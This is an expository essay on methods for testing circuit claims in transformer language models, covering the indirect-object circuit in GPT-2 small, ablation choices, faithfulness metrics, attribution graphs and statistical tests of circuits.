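Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. Researchers have since recognised a more general activity called copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of something the network is already copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) places the negative name movers alongside copy-suppression heads. Copy suppression depends on what other heads are doing, so tests on one head in isolation can miss it.

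The names of the classes are also more widely known than the evidence for them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes this circuit from the published literature. In that answer, S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" John's logit, whereas in the original account they redirect the name movers' attention, which lowers the logit only indirectly. Ablating the heads would hurt the prediction under either description. The answer also lists head 5.8 (layer 5, head 8) as a standard induction head, though Wang and colleagues found that its attention to the relevant token was weak.

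### Attention patterns

An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from. Name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, as expected if they find and copy it. But the pattern doesn't show what information the head takes, or whether anything later uses it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need causal tests.

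The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but they mostly carry the position of the *first* "John", which earlier heads have written into the residual stream at the second one. Someone who looked only at their attention pattern could wrongly conclude that they mostly carry the name "John".

Labels based on attention also depend on the thresholds and input samples used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns heads roles such as "previous token" and "induction" by averaging their attention over examples and applying thresholds. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7–35% of the labels, and only 77–87% of heads kept the same label on fresh input samples.

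### Tests of copying

A copying test measures what a head would write if it attended fully to one token. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output weights, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is how often the original name is among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of their output was reversed.

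This is good evidence of a general ability to copy names. The test is slightly artificial, because a head in layer 9 normally reads a stream that many more layers have written to. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked real runs and found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). The copying test does not show why the head attends to one name rather than another, which determines whether the network outputs "Mary" or "John".

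### Analysis of the weights

Weights show what a head can match and copy on any input, as in Elhage and colleagues' analysis of induction heads. An investigator can also check whether one head writes in directions that another reads. *MDC / Glennan New Mechanism*, a project page that turns the mechanists' requirements into tests for circuits, proposes this score for a connection from head $A$ to the queries of head $B$:

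$$\frac{\lVert W_O^A W_Q^B\rVert}{\lVert W_O^A\rVert\,\lVert W_Q^B\rVert},$$

where $W_O^A$ is the output matrix of $A$, $W_Q^B$ is the query matrix of $B$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $A$ writes in only one direction and $B$ reads only that direction, the score is 1. If $B$ reads only a perpendicular direction, it is 0.

The raw score is hard to interpret because two heads that share a 64-dimensional space perfectly and use every direction in it equally score only 1/8. Scores should therefore be compared with those of random heads or random directions. Even a high score shows only that a connection is available, and the project page says that researchers must study activations to learn whether the network uses it. The page pairs the score with tests of whether each head carries out its supposed operation, such as firing only when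 two conditions hold, and notes that a head can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Changed inputs

The most persuasive evidence comes from predicting what a head will do when the text changes. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. They separated these by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original run:

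| Source of the S-inhibition heads' output | Mary's lead |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 3.55 |
| Random names in the same positions | 2.45 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" trade places | −0.99 |
| Both signals inverted | −3.16 |

The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It depends on relative position, since adding words to the start of the sentence left the lead at 3.57. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply this signal. Altering the position signal in their outputs reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as the same change to the S-inhibition heads did. Altering only the name signal had less than 8% of that effect. Researchers already knew that induction heads copy the next token, but here the heads signal a position, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how they do it.

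Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design text that should make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. Before the sentence in which John gives something away, they added one that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the algorithm more than any claim about a particular head, because any method that discards repeated names should make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

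A stricter test moves a head's output into a prompt that asks for something else. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied this test to heads in three networks with 7–8 billion parameters. One head in a version of Qwen seemed to carry the instruction to add or subtract clock times. Removing it and four other heads damaged the answers, its output contained decodable information about the task, and restoring its own output repaired 82% of the damage. If the head carried the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the network add.

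The transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But a control patch from a prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something about the context in general. None of the heads Quirke tested passed. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of network and task, and Quirke had no example of this kind of transfer succeeding with a head in a real network, so the results don't rule out heads that would pass. They do show that three common kinds of evidence can support a role that a fourth fails to confirm.

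### Roles in a newer circuit

Gao and Gao tested roles on a different task in three networks with three to four billion parameters. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and ends with a sentence for the network to label. They claim that *writer heads* record each sentence's class at its label, and that *reader heads* at the end of the prompt attend to labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence's and copy those labels.

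This account says what should pass through a reader's keys and what should pass through its values. If someone swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout, the values should carry the change, because they hold the label. If someone replaces one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the keys should carry it. Gao and Gao tested the eight most selective readers in Qwen3-4B by patching in keys or values from the changed prompts, and measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

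| Change to the prompt | Effect through values | Effect through keys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Swap one sentence's class | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Both predictions held. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the answer by only 0.08, so the readers respond to the class rather than the particular sentence. These results distinguish matching from copying inside the same heads, which removing the heads could not do.

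Gao and Gao also wrote down an exact rule for how much attention a reader gives to matching labels. If $N$ labels appear and $n$ of them match, the share should be

$$m = \frac{n\,w}{n\,w + (N-n) + C},$$

where $w$ is the weight of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and $C$ covers everything else the head could attend to. With $w = 2$ and $C = 10$, six matches among twelve labels give 0.43, and nine among eighteen give 0.49. When they fitted the constants on twelve-example prompts, the rule also predicted attention in prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen.

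The description failed on eighteen examples. The median error rose to 0.15, although Gao and Gao had required it to be less than 0.07. One head gave matching labels a total of 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. Each reader gives matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention, which the labels share. A looser description, such as "attends to matching labels", would still have been true of the longer prompts, so testing it would not have revealed the mistake.

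The roles mostly belong to groups of components. Removing any one of the roughly ninety readers in Qwen3-4B changed the answer by at most 0.09, and removing six named writers had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao therefore test groups and the directions they write or read. This fits the permissive view of parts, which can count all the readers as one part.

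### Which units could be parts?

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes units built into the network from units that researchers learn on top of it. Heads and neurons are built in, so researchers can list them and test them one by one. Finding directions that combine many neurons usually requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the original network's activity from a few active features in a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the process of finding them is correlational. Showing that they affect behaviour requires an intervention.

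MLP layers are especially hard to analyze. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an interpretable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing the feature neuron by neuron either produces unmanageably large circuits or fails to separate what holds for one input from what holds in general.

Parameter components are a fourth option. A researcher writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, $W = P_1 + \dots + P_k$, and treats each as a unit. These components have one clear advantage over directions, since a matrix turns inputs into outputs while a direction only represents a result. But a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the researcher needs a further condition to choose one, such as that the network should need only a few components on any given input.

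| Unit | Does it exist in the network as built? | Does it have its own rule for turning inputs into outputs? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | Yes | It may do several jobs, or share one job with many heads |
| Neuron | Yes | Yes | The same, often more severely |
| Sparse feature | No, researchers learn it | Only in the tool that finds it | The network may compute it differently |
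| Parameter component | Its sum with the others does | Yes | Many different splits are possible |

No unit is best in every respect. Heads and neurons are the safest units to treat as parts, but it is often hard to describe clearly what they do. Sparse features often have a clearer activity, but it is less certain that they are parts of the model.

### One component, several jobs

It is harder to claim that a head has one definite activity when it does different things on different texts. In GPT-2 small, most of the name movers, negative name movers and backup heads also affect the prediction on repeated random tokens, which contain no names. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a similar overlap in two-step questions, where the network must find an intermediate fact before giving the final answer. Many components helped with both steps, so the paper treats its role labels as biases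 rather than a division into separate modules.

A mechanist can reply that a component's activity is relative to the behaviour being explained. The tongue helps with both speech and swallowing, and it has a definite role in each. On this view, to explain how GPT-2 small picks "Mary", a mechanist only has to describe what each head does in that task.

Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Mohapatra and Bassett's *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026). Their prompts stated whether certain arrows in a small diagram were present, and the instruction asked about one of them. Without changing the text, they added a vector to the network's early activity that switched the network to a different arrow. The same later heads then responded to whether the new arrow was present, instead of the original one.

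The heads' influence on one another also changed. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how changing one head alters a later head, separately with and without the switch. Predicting with the estimate for the current condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced squared error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The reduction was only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B, so an explanation that ignored the task would have predicted this influence almost as well in that model.

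This differs from a change in a component's activity during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the first attention layer of a small transformer averages over the whole sequence at some stages of training and attends to the preceding item at others. Because the weights changed between these stages, the layer should be counted as a different component at each.

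If a head may have a different activity for every behaviour, someone can always describe it as "helping to produce this answer", which adds nothing to the claim that the head makes a difference to that answer. An explanation should therefore describe what the head does in terms that apply beyond the answer at hand, and identify what determines which job it does. The name movers meet this standard fairly well, because they copy whichever name they attend to, and their queries determine which name that is.

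### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, March 2025) explains a network by studying a more interpretable stand-in, which has a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The transcoder is a large set of learned features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP layers' outputs.

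The method then explains a single prompt in four steps:

1. Run the network on the prompt, and keep its attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's version, plus an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the output. As *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the method, explains, fixing the attention and rescaling makes these effects linear. If a feature has activation 3 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.5, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input.
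4. Draw the result as a graph whose nodes are input tokens, features, error terms and output logits.

The researchers tested the graphs on an 18-layer language network. Anyone can check a graph's predictions by intervening on the network. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets users set a feature to any value and see how the network's output changes. If a feature is supposed to promote "Mary", turning it off should lower the logit for "Mary".

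Passing this test shows that the feature corresponds to something whose change has the predicted effect, but not that the feature is part of the network. The network has no unit that switches on according to the transcoder's rule, and two MLPs can produce the same outputs by different internal steps. A feature that contributes to several layers could also represent work that the network does layer by layer. On a permissive view, the direction a feature writes in can still count as a part, since it exists in the network's own residual stream. But the rule for when the feature becomes active is only a claim about the transcoder until someone compares it with the original neurons.

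The method has known gaps. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that the largest transcoder led to the same top prediction as the original network on only 50% of prompts. Error terms make up the difference on each prompt, but the activity of these nodes is unknown. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a network took.

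An attribution graph that takes the attention patterns as given also can't explain why they arise. In the sentence about Mary and John, it can trace what flows from "Mary" to the output, but the central question is why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

### Replacing each step with a program

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, test explanations more directly. They require the explanation to be a program with as many steps as the network has stages. One function translates the network's activity into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activity. A valid explanation must then satisfy four axioms, each on all but a small proportion $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

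1. *Prefix equivalence.* Running the program from the start up to any step gives the same symbols as translating the network's activity at that stage.
2. *Component equivalence.* Each step gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own translated activity.
3. *Prefix replaceability.* Replacing all stages up to any point with the program leaves the network's final answer unchanged.
4. *Component replaceability.* Replacing a single stage with its step of the program leaves the answer unchanged.

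The prefix axioms matter because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of them. The equivalence axioms check whether the intermediate steps correspond. Interchange interventions don't directly confirm this because, as Palumbo and colleagues note, interchange accuracy compares only final outputs.

The investigator partly decides what counts as "the same symbols". Palumbo and colleagues re-examined a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition. When they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same later effects, the explanation passed almost perfectly. When they rounded one stage's values to one decimal place, it failed on every input.

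Their main example is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables meets them all. Each formula had ten conditions and at most five variables, so there were 32 possible assignments. The network answered correctly 99.76% of the time.

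Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer collects the two halves of each condition. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons then check the formula against various assignments, and strong activity in any one of these neurons makes the network answer "satisfiable". The researchers considered two accounts of these neurons. In the simple account, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more complicated one uses decision trees, because some neurons become less active when certain assignments satisfy the formula.

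| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas where the account gets the neurons' states wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Formulas where substituting the account changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The figures are upper confidence limits. The simple account preserves the network's answers better but is much worse at predicting what the neurons do. An investigator who looked only at the answers would therefore choose the less accurate description of the parts.

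Even the decision trees do not fully describe what the neurons do. They predict which neurons will be active for a given formula, but do not show how the weights produce that result. Palumbo and colleagues also had to set active neurons to 2, although they counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, substituting the decision trees changed the answer on up to 24.9% of formulas. How strongly a neuron fires evidently affects the network's answer, and a description of neurons as only "on" or "off" omits this.

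## What does an ablation show under each requirement?

For much of the evidence for circuits, researchers ablate part of a network and look only at the network's output. This has the same weakness as judging the 2-SAT accounts by their answers alone. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on what they removed, what they replaced it with and which texts they used.

### Removing one component, or everything else

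Investigators use ablation for two experiments that are easy to confuse. In the first, they remove a single component from an otherwise intact network. If the behaviour gets worse, the other components could not fully compensate for its loss on the texts tested. In the second, they keep the proposed circuit and ablate everything outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it, given the values used to replace the ablated components' outputs.

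A component can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the score is the product of what two heads write, and each head writes 1. Setting either head to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so both are necessary. Neither is sufficient, because a circuit containing only one of them also scores 0. A circuit can also be sufficient even though removing it lowers the score only slightly, if other components can take over.

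Activation patching adds two more experiments, which start from an altered text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out all four:

| Text the network runs on | What the investigator replaces | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit's outputs, with those from the altered text | The behaviour disappears |
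| Original | All other outputs, with those from the altered text | The behaviour survives |
| Altered | The circuit's outputs, with those from the original text | The behaviour returns |
| Altered | All other outputs, with those from the original text | The behaviour stays absent |

The second and third experiments both test whether the circuit is enough, but the third is easier to pass. In the third, the investigator restores the circuit's outputs in a run on the altered text, so the effects of those outputs can also travel through connections that the circuit leaves out.

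### What to put in a component's place

Researchers cannot simply delete a component's output, because later components need some input. They have four common replacements:

- *Zero ablation* inserts a vector of zeros, which removes everything the component writes. Later components may never have met such an input in training, so part of any damage may come from the strangeness of the zeros.
- *Mean ablation* inserts the component's average output over a set of texts. It removes what varies among those texts and keeps what they share.
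- *Resample ablation* inserts the component's output on another text. It also keeps whatever the two texts have in common.
- *Optimal ablation* inserts the constant that does the least damage.

In symbols, optimal ablation replaces the output of component $v$ with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\, v \leftarrow a)\big],$$

where $L$ is the network's loss on text $x$ when $v$ always writes $a$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the reason for this choice. The best constant contains no information about the text. If zeros or averages cause a greater loss, the excess must come from the inserted value itself, an effect the paper calls spoofing. The other methods can therefore overstate a component's importance.

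Resampling fits Craver and colleagues' matching condition better than averaging does, because it inserts a value that the component produces on some input. The component may never produce its average value. If a head writes +1 for one name and −1 for another, and the two names are equally common, its average is 0, which it never writes.

But resampling can also insert a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean ablation of the whole network gave roughly the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the altered text always named an athlete from a different sport, and the inserted outputs carried information about that sport into the run.

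Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing a component's output with its output from another text that the explanation treats as equivalent. Miller and colleagues note that the full method requires an explanation of each node, which ordinary circuit tests do not. If a component supposedly detects whether a number is even, the researcher replaces its output on a text with an even number with its output on another such text, and expects the model's behavior to stay the same. Passing supports the variable claim, that the component's output matters only through whether the number is even, but does not show how the component tells even numbers from odd ones.

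### A component that always writes 5

Suppose a component outputs 5 on every text, and the score is that output minus 3, so the normal score is 2. Zero ablation changes the score to −3. Mean ablation leaves it at 2, because the component's average output is 5. Resampling also inserts 5, and so does optimal ablation if the loss is the distance from the normal score.

The component matters in one test but not the others, and it carries no information about the input in any of them. Under the weak causal standard, it makes a difference compared with writing nothing but not compared with writing its own average, so a claim that it makes a difference is incomplete unless it names the alternative. The variable claim is false, as it was for the head that always writes the same vector, but the component could still be part of the mechanism if later components rely on the constant. Neither ablation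 shows whether they rely on it for this behaviour in particular or for everything the network does.

Miller and colleagues found a real case in a network built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. At each position, this network outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection supplies an attention head with only the token positions, which are the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, but resampling leaves it intact.

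In an earlier study, Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. Their three automatic search methods relied on resampling or an approximation to it, so the searches seemed to make mistakes when judged against that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

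They conclude that the best circuit for a set of texts is undefined until someone chooses an ablation. They recommend zero ablation for explaining why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all in the sentence about Mary and John, and mean ablation for explaining why it picks "Mary", given that it will output a name. In the mechanists' terms, choosing an ablation is partly choosing which phenomenon to explain, so two researchers who find different circuits for "the same" task need not disagree.

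### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m$ be the score for the behaviour, such as Mary's lead over John in logits. A common measure of faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\text{full})$ is the intact network's score, $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. If these are 3.5, 3.0 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

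Faithfulness can exceed 1, as can the fractions that researchers report for activation patching. A circuit that leaves out heads like the negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, might score 4.1, for a faithfulness of 1.2. Such a circuit is a worse copy of the network because it does the task better than the network does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma network. Including more features moved faithfulness slowly towards 1, though not steadily.

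Wang and colleagues added two further criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit is *complete* if it keeps behaving like the network when the same components are missing from both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(\text{full} \setminus K).$$

If the full network scores much higher than the circuit when $K$ is removed from both, the circuit has left out something that helps when $K$ is gone. A circuit is *minimal* if, for each of its components $v$, there is some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ after $K$ changes the score considerably. $K$ is needed because one component can hide another's contribution.

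These criteria take a lot of computation to check. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) subsets, so investigators have to sample or search them.

Faithfulness supports the claim that the circuit is enough for the behaviour. Completeness supports the claim that the circuit leaves out nothing relevant, which the 2021 version of mutual manipulability cannot establish. Minimality supports the claim that every listed component makes a difference in some setting. But a circuit could meet all three criteria without anyone knowing what any of its components does or which variable it carries.

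### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues listed six choices behind any faithfulness score:

1. how finely to divide the network;
2. whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
3. which replacement to use;
4. whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some;
5. whether to remove the original signal or restore it;
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

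They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices throughout.

Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. The original evaluation used mean ablation of components at specific positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the network's lead for the right name. Ablating connections instead of components gave substantially higher percentages. The percentages were usually lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at specific ones. Some combinations gave percentages above 100% or below 0%. The circuit's definition specifies both connections and positions, so ablating connections at specific positions represents it best. The median in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the ablation method in a circuit that completes Python documentation.

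The percentage also depends on whether we average the leads before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the network's. Suppose the network's lead is 4 on one text and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the leads first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower percentage for their circuit.

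Averages also hid large differences between texts. On some texts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the lead, presumably because the network's own lead there was close to zero. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across texts as well as a good average. Low variance matters more than the exact average for both causal standards, because a circuit that overshoots on half the texts and undershoots on the rest does not make the same difference as the network on any of them.

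### Comparing circuits with random ones

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested six published circuits, two of them built with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Their three strict tests work as follows:

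- *Equivalence.* On a randomly chosen text, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to get the better score. The test allowed a range of 40–60%.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full network's score.
- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it, which they assumed to be useless.

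| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the last task, the network completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the circuit for this task, and about 20% of those in the circuit for indirect objects, with little effect on faithfulness.

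The failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no significant evidence against it, and a test with too little power would pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault.

Both GPT-2 circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's size. Since even a large random circuit is likely to lack something essential, this result is good evidence that the published circuits contain important connections.

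The damage from removing a circuit was a poorer guide. When outputs were replaced with those from altered texts, ablating the entire network did less harm than ablating only the circuit on both GPT-2 tasks. This did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop in the score may therefore depend on a mismatch between the inserted outputs and the remaining ones, so its size does not measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

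### How certain is a score?

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tries to make such scores easier to interpret by defining each one as an average over a stated population of texts and interventions, then calculating how far the measured average might be from the true one. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for this, so Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks.

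He applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each test ran the network on an altered text and restored the circuit's outputs from the original. Each circuit recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the effect on average. For the 13-head circuit, 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for 95%. A circuit of three name movers needed 110 tests for 90%.

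These precise results do not show that three heads perform the task alone. In the run on the original text, earlier heads had already directed the name movers towards the right name, so restoring the name movers' outputs also restores the effects of that earlier work. Asiaee also sets every score below 0 to 0 and every score above 1 to 1, which removes the extreme values that troubled Miller and colleagues.

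Asiaee's other experiment shows how strongly a conclusion can depend on the choice of interventions. He compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, swapping some of their internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, it agreed only 68.9% of the time. Both figures can be correct because they measure agreement at different swap rates. Asiaee accepts that his method only estimates a chosen quantity. It cannot establish that the quantity captures the network's causal structure.

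### Two descriptions that predict the same loss

Suppose every test sentence has the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so the right name always comes first. One head adds 2 points to Mary's lead, and ablating it removes them. A researcher who has seen the head attend to "Mary" might say that it copies the name it attends to. Another might say that it favours the first name in the sentence. Both descriptions predict the same drop in Mary's lead on every test sentence, however many there are.

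Reversing the names separates them. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is still "Mary", but "John" now comes first:

| Description of the head | Effect of ablation when Mary comes first | Effect when John comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the attended name, and attends to "Mary" both times | Mary's lead falls by 2 | Mary's lead falls by 2 |
| Favours the first name | Mary's lead falls by 2 | Mary's lead rises by 2 |

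The ablation is the same in both columns. We can distinguish the descriptions by making a change to the text for which they predict different results.

Even swapping the names may not be enough. If the head attends to "John" when the order changes, it could be copying whichever name it attends to and also favouring the first name by attending to it. The researcher would then have to force the head's attention onto the second name. If the head copies, this should raise the second name's logit.

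Wang and colleagues used both orders, so they avoided the simplest version of this mistake. But their overall score averaged the two, which hid a difference between them. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was systematically more faithful when the right name came second.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who draw on neuroscience to study artificial networks, make the same point more generally. They argue that circuit studies can connect structure to behaviour causally, but that a fuller understanding also requires carefully breaking down the behaviour itself. Here, that means recognising that "picks the right name" and "picks the first name" are different behaviours, though they could not be told apart using the original sentences.

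### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose a general rule for what researchers may conclude. They use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels:

1. *Association:* does a head's output vary with the behaviour?
2. *Intervention:* does changing the output change the behaviour, on average over some texts?
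3. *Counterfactual:* on this particular text, would the answer have been different if the output had been?

Evidence from one level does not establish claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place ablation and patching on the second level. A patching experiment on a head can support the claim that intervening on that head changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. It cannot establish that the head is *the* mechanism, because other routes to the same answer may exist. Nor can it establish that the result will hold for all similar texts, which needs tests on other texts.

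Their treatment of the third level is less convincing. They say that patching alone does not support a counterfactual claim, because such a claim requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed. But the network's own equations are that model. As Asiaee points out, nothing in the network is random once the text and the intervention are fixed, so an investigator can run the same text with and without the ablation and see whether the answer changes. This test leaves open whether zeros, an average or another text's output is the right replacement for the component's output, and whether a different component could have done the same job.

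Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of each claim's method with the level its wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above the level of the evidence. The average rate was 64% for the 16 papers on finding circuits.

These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original annotation, and its agreement with six other language models on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). Treating some conventional phrases as harmless brings the total down to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

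The coding scheme also merges two requirements that should be separate. It puts "computes", "performs" and "this head does X" on the counterfactual level, together with "*the* circuit". But knowing that an answer would have changed without a head does not show what the head does. The scheme's accepted methods for this level include causal scrubbing, tests of necessity and proofs of uniqueness, but not copying tests, which are much more direct evidence that a name mover copies. The study is right that an ablation alone does not justify "copies", but moving up Pearl's ladder would not justify it either.

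### Lesions and double dissociations

Neuroscientists had to solve a similar problem when interpreting brain damage. If a lesion in one area impairs speech, the area may be part of a mechanism for speech, or it may supply something that every task needs. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide that applies neuroscience's standards to circuits, compares the second case to cutting a factory's power line, which stops production even though the line is not part of any particular manufacturing process.

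The classic remedy, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice formalised in 1988, is a double dissociation. Damage to area A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to area B impairs Y but not X. In GPT-2 small, one could ablate the circuit for indirect objects and the circuit for later years in turn, and measure both tasks each time. A clear result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Ablated circuit | Loss on names | Loss on years |
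|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 80% | 5% |
| Later years | 10% | 70% |

If the first row were 80% and 75%, the supposed name circuit would look more like a bottleneck. With more circuits and tasks, the table becomes a larger grid, and specific circuits should cause large losses only on its diagonal. *The Neuroscience Lens* notes that most circuit evaluations report only one cell, the loss on the circuit's own task, so they cannot rule out a bottleneck. It also recommends comparing each circuit with random, equally sized groups of components.

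A double dissociation shows that two circuits affect different behaviors, but not that they perform different activities. If one circuit copied names and another copied years, ablating them could produce a perfect double dissociation even though both perform the same activity on different inputs.

A component can be a part even if ablating it shows no dissociation, because it damages other tasks as well. Most of the name movers also affect predictions on repeated random tokens, so ablating them damages two tasks. A head that copies whatever it attends to should be useful in several tasks, so this generality is one reason to believe the description. Dissociation is therefore a good way to check for generic disruption, but it shouldn't be required for a component to count as a part.

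The analogy with lesions is also limited because brains can reorganise over weeks or months after an injury, whereas ablating a head takes effect at once and leaves the network's weights unchanged. *The Neuroscience Lens* points out that some of the damage may arise only because the network had no chance to adapt. One could test this by training the damaged network further to see whether the behaviour returns. A recovery would show that the network can learn to do without the head, but the intact network may still have relied on it.

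### Changing the behaviour and examining the components

Ablation tests only the bottom-up half of Craver's mutual manipulability. The top-down half requires a change to the behaviour to change the part.

*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes retraining GPT-2 small until it no longer completes sentences with the indirect object, then checking whether the name movers' weights still copy names. The guide says that constitutive relevance requires this kind of test and that researchers rarely carry it out.

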